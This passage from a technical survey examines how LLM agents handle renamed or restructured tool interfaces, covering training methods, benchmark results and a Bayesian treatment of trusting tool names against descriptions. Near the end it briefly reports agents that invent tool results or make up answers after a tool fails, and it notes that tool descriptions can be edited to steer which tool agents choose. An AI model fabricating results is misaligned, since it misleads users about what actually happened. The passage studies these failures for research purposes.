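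Agent-FLAN's low starting scores further weaken the link. With the original names, it scored below 9 in four of the six environments, so it had few points to lose. In the database environment, its score started at 28.3 and hardly changed, but the smallest AgentLM gained about 5 points there. The shop was the only environment where Agent-FLAN's score was high enough to fall far, and it collapsed there, although it still scored 13.6 with synonyms, compared with 1.25 for the smallest AgentLM. The conversational format may have helped a little, but it doesn't train a model to handle changing names.

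### Adding altered runs

Lv and colleagues developed *perturbation-augmented fine-tuning*, which gives an agent that practice by altering some of the recorded runs. If $D$ is the set of original runs and $G(D)$ the set of altered ones, the training mixture is

$$(1-\alpha)\,D \;\cup\; \alpha\,G(D)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of altered runs, normally 0.3. The researchers altered the runs in three ways:

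- *Altered names.* A language model rewrites tool names and descriptions with synonyms and small insertions.
- *Altered feedback.* In the middle of a run, a tool returns something unexpected, such as a message that it is obsolete and that another tool has replaced it. The agent learns to produce the call that corrects the problem.
- *Unsolvable tasks.* A necessary tool fails permanently, with no alternative, and the agent learns to say that it cannot complete the task.

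The table shows the effect on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent after 800 training steps. The first two columns of results give the change from ordinary accuracy, in per cent. The last gives the share of impossible tasks that the agent correctly refused:

| Training | Old use forbidden | Error names a replacement | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −29.8 | −8.5 | 12.2 |
| Original runs only | −50.4 | −45.3 | 0.2 |
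| With altered names | −14.9 | −34.2 | 2.1 |
| With altered feedback | −30.1 | −3.2 | 1.7 |
| With unsolvable tasks | −38.9 | −36.5 | 99.2 |
| With all three | −4.1 | −5.3 | 99.6 |

Used alone, training with altered names did the most to stop the agent from using a familiar tool when its description forbade it, but did little to make the agent switch tools after an error. Training with altered feedback helped most with switching tools and did little to prevent forbidden use. Agents therefore seem to need separate practice in reading names and in reacting to errors, although combining the two methods worked better on the forbidden-use test than either did alone.

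Changing the proportion of altered runs from 30% made less difference. The loss on the forbidden-use test was 6.9% with 20% altered runs and 5.3% with 40%.

After 200 steps, the agent trained on all three kinds of altered run scored 28.6% above the baseline on the forbidden-use test. The baseline is probably the ordinary accuracy of the agent trained on the original runs, since an agent is unlikely to exceed its own ordinary accuracy by that much on a harder test. If so, accuracy on the forbidden-use test was about 84% after 200 steps and 79% after 800. Robustness still declined a little with longer training, but from a much higher level than before.

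The method requires few resources because it changes only the data and needs no reinforcement learning. Lv and colleagues generated the alterations without using the test's specific variations, but the training runs included the same kinds of problem, such as obsolete tools and permanent failures. The results are therefore better evidence that agents can learn to handle changes developers foresee than that they have learned to read every interface carefully.

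### Varying the interface in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can use altered interfaces too. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, borrowed the idea from robotics, where developers vary friction, weights and lighting in a simulator so that a robot will cope with the real world. They started from the ToolRL recipe and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and replaced the training examples with 16 kinds of altered examples.

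Four kinds of change add typos or reword the request and the tool descriptions. Six add an unsuitable tool, usually one with the same name as the right one. The other six add misleading information about tools' costs or speeds. For example, the wrong tool's name might end in `_Budget` although its description gives a higher price, so an agent that relies on the name would choose it.

The researchers tested the agents on 199 tasks and on altered versions of them. Some tests made the first tool call fail, for example with a timeout, which never happened in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and then the points lost under each kind of change:

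| | ToolRL | Half the examples altered | All examples altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original tasks | 63.8 | 65.8 | 64.3 |
| Accuracy on all the altered tasks | 40.4 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Loss from typos and rewording | 2.0 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Loss from unsuitable extra tools | 14.3 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| Loss from misleading costs and speeds | 45.0 | 36.4 | 33.1 |
| Loss from failed first calls | 31.5 | 23.2 | 23.1 |

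The agent's accuracy on the original tasks did not clearly change, and the accuracy it lost to misleading costs and speeds fell by about a quarter, to 33.1 points. OpenAI's o4-mini, a much stronger model, lost about the same amount, 32.6 points. A quarter of the ToolRL data already had masked names, so these gains came on top of some function masking.

Unsuitable extra tools caused as much trouble as before, even though the agent had trained with them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a 3-billion-parameter model may lack the capacity to tell apart tools with the same name.

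The improvement after failed calls is more surprising, because no training example contained a failed call. The ToolRL agent failed 808 of these tests, making no further call in 380 of them. The agent trained on altered examples failed 702, making no further call in about 240. Wrong calls rose slightly, from 428 to about 460, so the improvement came from giving up less often, which is useful but does not show that the agent understood the errors better.

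### Comparing choices across interfaces

Training on many interfaces rewards an agent for succeeding on each one but does not compare its behavior across them. Tajdini and colleagues argue that an agent can therefore do well on every training interface while relying on a shortcut that fails when the interface changes in a new way. Their method, *Cross-Interface Policy Regularization* (CIPR), adds a penalty for treating equivalent tools differently.

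CIPR first gives every tool and argument a neutral name but keeps the descriptions the same, so `forecast(city, date)` becomes `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)`. When the agent is in use, a program called an adapter renames the tools in the same way and translates the agent's calls back into the real names. In function masking, by contrast, the agent sees the real names after training.

The method then makes an altered copy of the interface. It gives each tool a *degraded twin*, a copy with a worse description or an unrelated argument in place of one the task needs. For example, the weather agent might see a second forecast tool marked as deprecated. The method also renumbers and reorders all the tools, so neither a tool's number nor its position indicates which one is right.

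At each decision, the agent can call a tool or answer without one. CIPR reads the probabilities of these options from the model. Let $c$ be the probability that the model begins a tool call, and let $q_a$ be the probability it then gives to the name of tool $a$. The *action distribution* is

$$P(a) = c \cdot \frac{q_a}{\sum_b q_b} \qquad\qquad P(\text{no call}) = 1 - c$$

where the sum covers all the tools in the current list. CIPR matches equivalent tools, so `function_01` in one interface might correspond to `function_42` in the other. If $P$ is the distribution under the neutral interface and $P'$ the one under the altered interface, the difference between them is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*

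$$D(P' \,\|\, P) = \sum_a P'(a)\,\ln\frac{P'(a)}{P(a)}$$

which is zero when the two are equal. Suppose that under the neutral interface the weather agent gives the forecast tool a probability of 0.8, a tool for past weather 0.1 and no call 0.1. After the tools get new numbers, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The divergence is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.32$$

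Training reduces this divergence by moving the second distribution towards the first. The neutral interface does not contain the degraded twins, so their reference probability is zero, which would make the divergence infinite. CIPR replaces the zero with $10^{-12}$. A twin with a probability of 0.1 then adds about 2.5 to the divergence, far more than the disagreement in the example does.

CIPR makes this comparison in two ways. The *rescoring* term takes one response, changes the tools' numbers throughout the prompt and the response, and compares the probabilities at each decision. It does not require the model to write anything new. The *rollout* term uses the full altered interface, with twins. Since extra tools can call for different reasoning, the agent writes four separate responses under each interface, and CIPR compares the average distributions. The full loss is

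$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 D_{\text{rescore}} + \lambda_2 D_{\text{rollout}}$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of the two terms.

The comparison cannot detect every shortcut. If an agent gives the right tool a probability of 1 under both interfaces, the divergence is zero, whether the agent relied on the descriptions or on some other cue that works in both. The penalty therefore helps only while the agent is still uncertain or makes mistakes. The penalty also excludes probability the agent gives to names missing from the current list, because the formula divides by the total for the listed tools, so only the task loss discourages calls to old names.

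### How much the comparison adds

Tajdini and colleagues tested CIPR with reinforcement learning on 2,501 function-calling questions. Besides typos and unsuitable extra tools, they added a cheaper or faster equivalent of the right tool and gave the familiar name to the worse one. In the "stated" version, the user asks for the cheaper or faster tool. In the "unstated" version, the user only asks the agent to describe the tools first. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

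| Model | Training | Names in the test | Original questions | Typos and extra tools | Cost or speed, stated | Cost or speed, unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | ToolRL | original | 73.3 | 71.6 | 29.3 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ToolRL | neutral | 70.7 | 68.9 | 46.0 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Varied interfaces | neutral | 74.0 | 71.5 | 51.5 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | CIPR | neutral | 74.9 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 42.3 |
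| Qwen3.5-4B | ToolRL | original | 84.8 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | ToolRL | neutral | 84.6 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Varied interfaces | neutral | 84.8 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | CIPR | neutral | 85.0 | 84.5 | 84.6 | 73.0 |

CIPR scored higher than varied interfaces alone in all eight comparisons, but only three of the differences (2.1, 2.7 and 2.3 points) are larger than the measurement error. All three concern cost and speed. Each model had only one training run, so some of these differences could also come from chance in training.

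Most of the improvement over ToolRL came from parts of the method other than the comparison. For the smaller model, average accuracy on the three altered tests rose from 40.6% to 56.1%. Neutral names at test time account for 8.9 points of this gain, training on varied interfaces for 4.7, and the comparison for 1.9.

The degraded twins were especially important. Without them, the smaller model's accuracy on the stated version fell from 53.6% to 48.1%. When the researchers instead added a single similar tool in training and left the list unshuffled, accuracy was 70.8% if the right tool came first and 16.5% if the worse one did. With the names hidden, the agent had learned to rely on position instead.

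CIPR with neutral names did less well on two other tests. RoTBench corrupts the names of tools and arguments. On the corrupted versions, the Qwen3.5 model trained with CIPR and neutral names scored 39.7%, well below the 49.0% for the model trained on varied interfaces alone. The second test uses longer customer-service conversations. On its unaltered retail tasks, the same CIPR model scored 57.3, compared with 58.1 for the model trained on varied interfaces and 66.7 for ToolRL with the original names. The results are noisy, but they suggest that neutral names may reduce performance on longer tasks.

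CIPR mainly improves the choice of tool. On the unstated version, Qwen3.5 trained with CIPR chose the more expensive or slower equivalent much less often than ToolRL with neutral names. But after choosing the right tool, it gave wrong arguments 11.6% of the time, compared with 12.1% for ToolRL. It also stopped without calling any tool slightly more often than ToolRL, typically after describing the tools and asking whether to proceed.

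### Repairing the shopping agent

Tajdini and colleagues also applied CIPR to the 7-billion-parameter AgentLM, whose WebShop score had fallen from 78.9 to 5.5 when `find` and `press` replaced `search` and `click`. Because the agent could already shop with the old names, they trained a copy, which saw neutral names, to match the original's choices. The rescoring term made the copy's choices consistent when the neutral names changed. The training required no new shopping runs.

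After training, the agent scored 76.0 when the actions were named `find` and `press`, and 81.0 with neutral names. Nothing in the method taught it those two synonyms, so the first score is strong evidence that its shopping ability had survived and that training could separate that ability from the old names.

Training explains less of the 81.0 score, because the original agent already reached 75.7 with the adapter. This is puzzling, since the same agent had scored only 2.4 in Gu and colleagues' store with the meaningless names `z1` and `z2`. The adapter may have presented the names more clearly, or it may have passed calls using the old names through to the store, where they would still work. Counting those calls would help show which explanation is right.

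Developers still need the adapter after training. The shopping agent failed completely when `search` and `click` swapped meanings, and the function-calling agent remained vulnerable to misleading names. On the stated cost and speed questions, with the tools in their original order, the smaller CIPR model scored 60.5% with neutral names but 28.7% with the original ones. ToolRL scored almost the same, at 59.7% and 29.6%. In this case, hiding the names each time the agent ran provided the protection, and CIPR training had hardly reduced the agent's reliance on familiar names.

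The adapter leaves the tools unchanged, but it has to translate every reference to a tool, including those in earlier messages. Training also takes more compute, because the rollout term needs a second set of responses for every prompt. And a developer must know which actions are equivalent. This is easy when a program has just renamed a list of tools, but harder for actions such as editing a piece of software.

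## Interfaces that change more than names

The adapter that repaired the shopping agent only had to translate names. But developers also change how they divide actions among tools. They can offer the same actions as many small tools, as one large tool with an argument that selects the action, or as a sequence of calls in which later calls need something from earlier ones.

Suppose an agent has to switch order 1042 to express delivery. This table shows three ways to write the change, following the patterns that Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, used for their tests:

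| Interface | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Small tools | `modify_order(order="1042", delivery="express")` |
| One large tool | `execute(operation="modify_order", modify_order::order="1042", modify_order::delivery="express")` |
| Dependent calls | `begin_modify_order()`, which returns the code `t7`, then `set_modify_order_order(txn_id="t7", order="1042")`, then `set_modify_order_delivery(txn_id="t7", delivery="express")`, then `commit_modify_order(txn_id="t7")` |

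All three have the same effect on the order. They differ in their *tool schema*, the formal declaration of the tools' names, descriptions, arguments and grouping.

### Nine ways to rewrite a set of tools

Liu and colleagues wrote a program that rewrites a tool schema and translates the agent's calls back into the original actions. They tested it in 12 made-up domains, such as a thermostat, a calendar and a car's navigation system, with 168 actions in all. Each of the 2,748 test requests needed one to six actions, and an agent succeeded only if it carried out exactly the right ones with the right values. If a call was in the wrong form, the program rejected it with an error message, and the agent could try again.

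The researchers used nine kinds of rewriting to produce 32 versions of the interface, counting the original. To check that the versions were equivalent, they ran known solutions through them and compared the resulting actions. They ran about 50,000 of these checks and found three programming errors, all before testing any models. They then tested nine open models on all 32 versions and two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, on 13 of them.

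The table gives an example of each kind of rewriting and the success rate of Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

| Rewriting | What changes for the agent | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | One tool for each action | 77 |
| Merge | One tool for all the actions in a domain | 36 |
| Split | Separate tools for the values of an argument, such as `modify_order_delivery_express` | 76 |
| Nest arguments | Arguments go inside a single object | 77 |
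| Rename | Names become meaningless, such as `fn_1748c5` | about 75 |
| Remove descriptions | Only names and arguments remain | 78 |
| Reorder arguments | Arguments appear in a different order | 78 |
| Transaction | The agent opens a transaction, sets each value and commits | 28 |
| Reference resolution | The agent first exchanges a value for a code | 77 |
| Schema discovery | The agent first requests the list of actions and arguments | 7 |

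Meaningless names changed the scores of eight of the nine open models by at most 3 points, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from 54% to 27%. Removing the descriptions lowered none of the nine scores by more than 4 points. A model can find the right tool from either its name or its description, so losing one of them usually lowers the score only slightly.

PIPE's renaming hurt many trained agents far more than renaming hurt the models here, probably because these models had not trained on recorded runs from these domains and so had no old names to revert to.

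Liu and colleagues report that merging all the tools in a domain lowered the nine open models' scores by a median of 19 points, though the losses they list for the individual models have a median of 17. Two models lost only 1 point each, while Gemma-4-12B fell from 79% to zero.

The loss depended heavily on where the arguments went. When the merged tool had a separate object for each action's arguments, Gemma lost only 3 points, but Qwen3-4B fell to 3%. When all the actions shared one object, every model lost at least 19 points. The two newest open models, both Qwen3.5, lost over 60 points with the shared object but at most 4 with the form in the order example.

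Scores also depended on which actions shared a tool. In one test, the researchers grouped all 168 actions into twelve tools with uninformative names. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60% when each tool contained the actions of one domain and 14% when the groups were random. Giving the single-domain tools informative names added at most 10 points for any model. The models therefore seem to have used what the actions in a tool had in common, even when the tool's name did not indicate it.

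Scores for many of the older models fell close to zero with transactions and schema discovery, while the Qwen3.5 models scored between 75% and 84%. Models that could follow the procedure often still failed on full requests. Qwen3-4B followed the transaction procedure correctly for 97% of simple, single instructions but succeeded on only 28% of the full requests.

The two closed models also varied by 32 points across equivalent interfaces. They did worst when the prompt listed the actions of all 12 domains.

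Liu and colleagues then rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks. Merging lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by only 1 point in the made-up domains, but on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, the score fell from 73% to 6%. In these tests the model got no error message and could not retry after a rejected call, so the stricter rules may account for part of the difference.

### The right action in the wrong form

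Liu and colleagues measured how often agents chose the right action but wrote the call in the wrong form. To do this, they ran a lenient version of the tests that executed such calls instead of rejecting them.

Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 70 points with the merged tool and regained 69 of them in the lenient test. Qwen3-4B regained 38 of the 41 points it had lost, and Qwen2.5-14B regained 15 of 22, so most of the loss for these three models came from the form of the call. Gemma-4-12B regained almost nothing because it kept retrying or asking for clarification without carrying out an action.

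The Qwen3 models typically called the original tool by its own name, which is like writing `modify_order(...)` instead of `execute(operation="modify_order", ...)`. This resembles the old-name calls in PIPE, but here the prompt still lists the original name as one of the operations that `execute` accepts, so the models did not need to remember it from training. They may instead have learned from other tools that an action's name goes at the start of the call, which would be a shortcut based on format.

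Small interventions often corrected this habit. Forcing only the first call of each task to fit the schema raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score with the merged tool from 7% to 74%, and Gemma's from 0% to 50%. For Qwen3-4B, a sentence explaining how to make the calls added 28 points with the merged tool and 45 with schema discovery.

Executing calls in the wrong form helped less with the multi-step procedures. With transactions, agents often wrote to a transaction they had never opened or failed to commit one. With schema discovery, they tended to give wrong argument values. Qwen2.5-32B scored 11 points lower with schema discovery in the lenient test, because it no longer received the error messages that had helped it correct itself.

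### Training on several interfaces

Liu and colleagues next trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 requests from eight of the domains. They used either the original interface alone or a mixture of seven versions, which included the merged tool, transactions, reference resolution and schema discovery. The table gives the untrained score in per cent and the change in points after each kind of training, averaged over three runs:

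| Interface in the test | Untrained | SFT, original only | SFT, mixture | RL, original only | RL, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77 | +2 | −8 | +5 | +4 |
| One tool per domain | 36 | +11 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
| One tool per domain, all domains listed | 66 | −26 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| Descriptions removed | 78 | 0 | −10 | +4 | +3 |
| Transaction | 28 | −10 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| Reference resolution | 77 | −13 | −4 | +6 | +11 |
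| Schema discovery | 7 | −5 | +67 | +6 | +68 |

SFT on the original interface raised the score there by 2 points but lowered it by 26 when the prompt listed one merged tool for each of the 12 domains. A developer who tested only the original interface would have seen only the small improvement. SFT on the mixture improved scores on the hardest versions but lowered them on the original interface and several other easy ones. Reinforcement learning on the mixture produced similar or larger improvements without lowering any score.

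The drop in score from SFT on the mixture is less certain than the averages suggest. Four runs that differed only in their random seed scored between 42% and 84% on the original interface. Scores also depended on how the training requests were worded. In a separate experiment with 1,000 examples, they averaged 71% with conversational requests and 57% with templated ones. The SFT runs in the table used templates, while the test requests were conversational, so part of the drop may come from that mismatch.

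With reinforcement learning, one set of mixture runs reached 75% on schema discovery when there was no penalty for moving away from the starting model, but only 25% with a small penalty. In Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiments, by contrast, a penalty of this kind helped preserve the use of new labels. The difference makes sense if the starting model could already read new labels but could not yet carry out schema discovery within a full task.

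Rejecting calls in the wrong form during training also helped. A model trained only on transactions scored 49% on schema discovery, which it had never practised, when its training environment rejected such calls, and about 8% when the environment executed them. Rejections without an explanation worked as well as those with one. These are single runs, but they fit the earlier argument that reinforcement learning cannot discourage an old form of call while that form still earns the reward.

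To see how far such training generalizes, the researchers ran another SFT experiment in which they trained the model on seven changes and also tested it on changes it had not seen. Its success rose by 14.6 points on the trained changes, 8.8 points on new combinations of them, and 11.2 points on a stronger version of one change, which divided a numeric argument into more ranges. Its success fell by 2.4 points on two changes that the researchers classed as new.

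Those two changes were similar to ones the model had trained on. One merged related actions into a few tools, whereas training had merged a whole domain. The other split tools by every argument with a fixed list of values, whereas training had split them by only one such argument. The model had apparently learned particular ways of writing calls rather than a general skill of working out a call's form from the schema.

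The gains were also small outside the made-up domains. On the existing benchmarks, reinforcement learning on the mixture added an average of 3 points for the changes used in training and 0.3 points for the others.

### Training with richer descriptions

Another approach is to train on one interface but explain it better. Kim, Choi and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld, the household game, in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026). A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, runs its calls and returns the results. Their simplest harness gave each tool a one-line description. A second also listed the tools that would work at each moment, and a third added full descriptions and a note of what the agent was carrying.

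Qwen2.5-7B was trained with two reinforcement learning methods, always with the same 13 tools, and the tools were then changed. A mild change turned `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` into `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")`. A stronger one reduced the 13 tools to five, and the same action became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`.

Agents trained with the simplest harness handled the mild change but not the stronger one. After reinforcement learning with one of the methods, the agent was worse than the untrained model at using the unfamiliar five-tool interface, completing 2.7% of the tasks compared with 13.5%.

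The other training method gave these results with the five tools:

| Harness | Calls with an invalid format | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| One-line descriptions | 81.2% | 47.8 |
| With a list of usable tools | 75.1% | 45.2 |
| With full descriptions and the carried object | 4.3% | 17.3 |

A list of usable tools made little difference, so the improvement probably came from the full descriptions. They may have given the agent a reason to read during training, or made the new tools clearer at test time.

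Many of the failed calls used names from neither interface, such as `GoTo("countertop 1")`, `GoToLocation("shelf 1")` and `goto_dresser()`. These errors show that the agents were not copying names from the prompt, but a count of old-name calls would miss them.

Kim and colleagues recommend designing the harness before training. With the original tools, an agent given the richest harness only after training scored 22.5 points lower than one that had trained with it. But that harness relies on a list of usable tools taken from the game's internal state, which many real programs cannot provide.

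### Coding agents in different harnesses

Companies and open-source projects offer many programming harnesses, and users often run the same model in several. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (July 2026), Vats and Golev compared three harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK). They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, on 50 programming and system tasks.

Qwen solved 48% to 50% of the tasks in each harness, and MiniMax solved 38% to 46%. The harnesses differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap approached statistical significance. (The paper's breakdown of failures implies slightly lower pass rates and a largest gap of 10 points.) Token use differed far more, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens as Goose for each solved task.

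With one run of 50 tasks, a gap of 8 points could be chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) controlled for this by also rerunning each model in the same harness. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 45 difficult programming tasks. Changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the model without changing the harness.

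No harness was best for all the models. On a larger set of tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not continue responses that had reached the length limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the difficult tasks.

These results differ from the large losses in Kim and colleagues' experiments, possibly because developers of general-purpose models can train them in many harnesses. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in several, including OpenCode and multiple versions of Claude Code. Across eight harness configurations, the finished model scored between 65.5% and 74.2% on one programming benchmark and between 84.1% and 90.6% on another. On the first benchmark, it scored lowest in OpenCode, even though its training had included that harness.

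Models that trained on runs from a single harness vary much more. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, compared such models with the versions that existed before this fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of 500 programming tasks that each solved:

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, fine-tuned on OpenHands runs | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
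| Nex-N1, fine-tuned on several formats | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, fine-tuned on OpenHands runs | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

SWE-Lego solved fewer tasks in OpenCode than its original model did, because OpenCode could not parse most of SWE-Lego's tool calls. The other losses are less clear-cut. In mini-SWE-agent, SWE-Lego kept 71% of its OpenHands score, while the original Qwen3-32B kept 28%. Nebius kept 41%, compared with 56% for its original model.

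Thangarajah and colleagues think the gap arises mainly because each harness has its own planning conventions, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. Asking two of the fine-tuned models to start by writing a plan raised their scores by only about 2 points. Planning may explain part of the gap, but SWE-Lego's failure in OpenCode was a format problem.

*CoTrace* (2026) describes a similar problem with a model and harness that the researchers had improved together. With a different harness and benchmark, the model after SFT solved an average of 18.3 of 89 tasks, compared with 18.7 for the original model. Because both the harness and the tasks had changed, we cannot tell from this result alone which one removed the gain.

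### Fitting the tools to the model

Some developers advise users to keep the tools a model was trained on. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* strongly recommends its exact version of `apply_patch`, a tool for editing files, because the model was trained on that format for describing changes. If users replace terminal commands with separate tools, OpenAI advises keeping the names, arguments and outputs close to those of the original commands, to be "as in-distribution as possible". Other custom tools can work but need more tuning. For these, OpenAI recommends clear names and results that look different from those of familiar tools, so that the model does not fall back into "old habits".

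Users of this tool do not have to declare its arguments because, according to OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, the model can already construct the calls. In its GPT-5.1 guidance, OpenAI also told developers of coding agents to switch to the named version of the tool.

Anthropic similarly fixes the schemas of some tools. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that users select its terminal and text-editing tools by specifying a type whose name includes a date. AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* adds that users of Anthropic's predefined tools are not allowed to supply their own description or schema.

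This is a sensible design when one team controls both the model and its tools, because a familiar format leaves fewer ways for a call to fail. Kim and colleagues point out that a small model trained for one fixed workflow can also be much cheaper to run than a large general one.

Problems arise when the tools change. AWS warns that each version of a predefined tool works only with certain models. For example, a request that combines Claude Opus 4.7 with the computer-use tool from October 2024 returns an error. Such an error is easy to notice, but an agent that mishandles a redesigned ordering tool may only complete fewer orders. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers must test every new interface design and, if necessary, train for it.

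However, a good harness can suit more than one model. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), researchers tuned a harness with GPT-5.4 at one reasoning setting. The harness also raised scores in all five other configurations they tried, which included other models and other settings of GPT-5.4.

Developers can test a new interface without running a full benchmark. In the made-up domains, ranking the versions on about 100 real requests per interface worked nearly as well as using all 2,748 (average rank correlation 0.81). Short tests of single calls were less reliable (0.57). After reinforcement learning on the mixture, Qwen3-4B passed at least 97% of such tests on the existing benchmarks, although its scores on the actual tasks had hardly improved.

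## What it would mean to understand an action

Most tests so far change the names or form of an agent's calls but not the actions themselves. An agent that understands an action should cope with such changes. It should also notice when a familiar name now refers to a different action.

### Invariance and sensitivity

*Invariance* means that an agent's choice of action stays the same when only the names change. Let $P_i(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ under interface $i$, whatever name the action has there. If interfaces $i$ and $j$ differ only in their names, invariance requires

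$$P_i(a \mid s) = P_j(a \mid s)$$

*Sensitivity* means that the choice of name changes when the meaning changes under the same name. Let $p_i(w \mid s)$ be the probability that the agent writes the name $w$, and suppose interface $j$ exchanges the meanings of $v$ and $w$. Sensitivity then requires

$$p_j(v \mid s) = p_i(w \mid s) \qquad p_j(w \mid s) = p_i(v \mid s)$$

If a shopping agent writes `click` 90% of the time on some page, it should write `search` 90% of the time on that page once the two names have swapped meanings.

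An agent can meet either condition without the other:

| How the agent chooses a name | Usual names and meanings | `find` and `press` | `search` and `click` swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers which name to write | works | fails | fails |
| Remembers familiar names, reads the list for new ones | works | works | fails |
| Reads the list, but can write only names from training | works | fails | works |
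| Reads the list every time | works | works | works |

A swap is also a renaming, so an agent invariant under every renaming would pass a swap test. But renaming tests such as PIPE use new names that the agent has no habit of writing, so an agent can pass them while still relying on what it memorized about the old names. Sensitivity also covers changes that renaming can't produce, such as the new rule for the adult-price tool in the experiments by Lv and colleagues.

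The choice also has to change in the right way. One of their agents stated the new rule correctly but then used a different one in its calculations.

### A button labelled STOP

Both conditions assume that everyone knows what an action means. In practice, an agent has to work out the meaning from the action's name, its description and what happens after a call.

If a manual says that the button labeled Q7 starts a machine, a technician who wants to start the machine presses Q7. An agent should likewise be able to use `z2` if the prompt clearly explains what it does. Some loss of accuracy would be forgivable, since a person with 26 such buttons would also sometimes press the wrong one.

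Suppose a button is labeled STOP but the manual says that it starts the machine. Pressing it without hesitation may not be the best response, because the manual could be for another model or contain a misprint. A careful technician would look for more evidence or try the button while nobody was near the machine. In most tests of agents, the descriptions are correct by design, but the agent has no way of knowing that. In a fair test, the agent should either be told that the descriptions are authoritative or be able to check them with little effort or risk.

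When a tool has no description, it is sensible for an agent to rely on the tool's name. Agents often face this situation. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) reports that many of the tool documents on RapidAPI, a large marketplace for software services, are incomplete. In the tests of rewritten tool schemas, removing descriptions reduces models' performance only slightly.

In the last case, the label and the manual both describe a button as a stop button, but pressing it makes the machine run faster. The technician should trust what the machine does over the text, unless the speed gauge is broken. Agents sometimes trust the results they observe too much and sometimes too little. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports that agents given plausible but wrong results adopted them, on average, more than a third of the time for every tool and 68% of the time for search. The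 imitation-trained agent of Lv and colleagues often treated a message redirecting it to another tool as a success, and invented results so that it could continue with its plan. Their reinforcement-learning agent recognised when a necessary tool had failed permanently, but still tended to make up an answer.

### Names as evidence

Designers usually name tools truthfully. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises them to use a verb and a noun, as in `search_web` or `send_email`, and to avoid vague names such as `process`. Programmers also rely on names when they read code. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* cites research on "beacons", recognisable features that help programmers guess what a piece of code does but can mislead them at first. The paper therefore accepts that models will rely on names to some extent, and examines whether that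 reliance stays in proportion when other evidence is missing or contradicts the names.

A tool's description can also be wrong, or written to make agents call the tool more often. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that editing a tool's description, without changing what the tool does, could greatly increase how often agents chose it over competing tools. An agent that always believed descriptions would be easy to manipulate.

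A small calculation shows when trusting the name is right. Suppose an agent wants to follow the Buy Now link. The prompt lists `click` with the description "runs a query" and `search` with the description "follows a link". Either the names are right and someone mixed up the descriptions, or the descriptions are right. Suppose that the two possibilities are equally likely at the outset, that names like these are right 98% of the time, and that descriptions on this badly maintained site are right 80% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the odds that the names are right are

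$$\frac{0.98}{0.02} \times \frac{0.20}{0.80} = 49 \times \frac{1}{4} = 12.25$$

This is a probability of about 92%, so the agent should write `click[Buy Now]`. If the descriptions were right 99% of the time, the odds would be 49/99, a probability of 33%, and the agent should write `search[Buy Now]`.

Suppose the agent writes `click[Buy Now]` and gets an error message. Even a correct call might fail 10% of the time because of some temporary fault, while a call to the wrong action fails 90% of the time. Each error then divides the odds by nine:

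| Errors from `click` | Odds that the names are right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.25 | 92% |
| 1 | 1.36 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 2% |

After two errors, the agent should switch to `search`. It should wait longer before switching if the errors could share a cause, such as an outage of the whole store, because the second error would then add little information.

The harm a mistake would do also matters. A wrong click in a store wastes one step, so the agent can try the likelier name. But if a wrong call did 100 times as much harm as checking first, a 7.5% chance of error would make guessing 7.5 times as harmful as checking on average, so the agent should check.

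This argument justifies an agent's trust in a name in its current list. It is a much weaker justification for the repeated old-name calls in PIPE, because the old name was no longer in the list and a single error message should have been enough to correct the mistake.

### When the name and the meaning disagree

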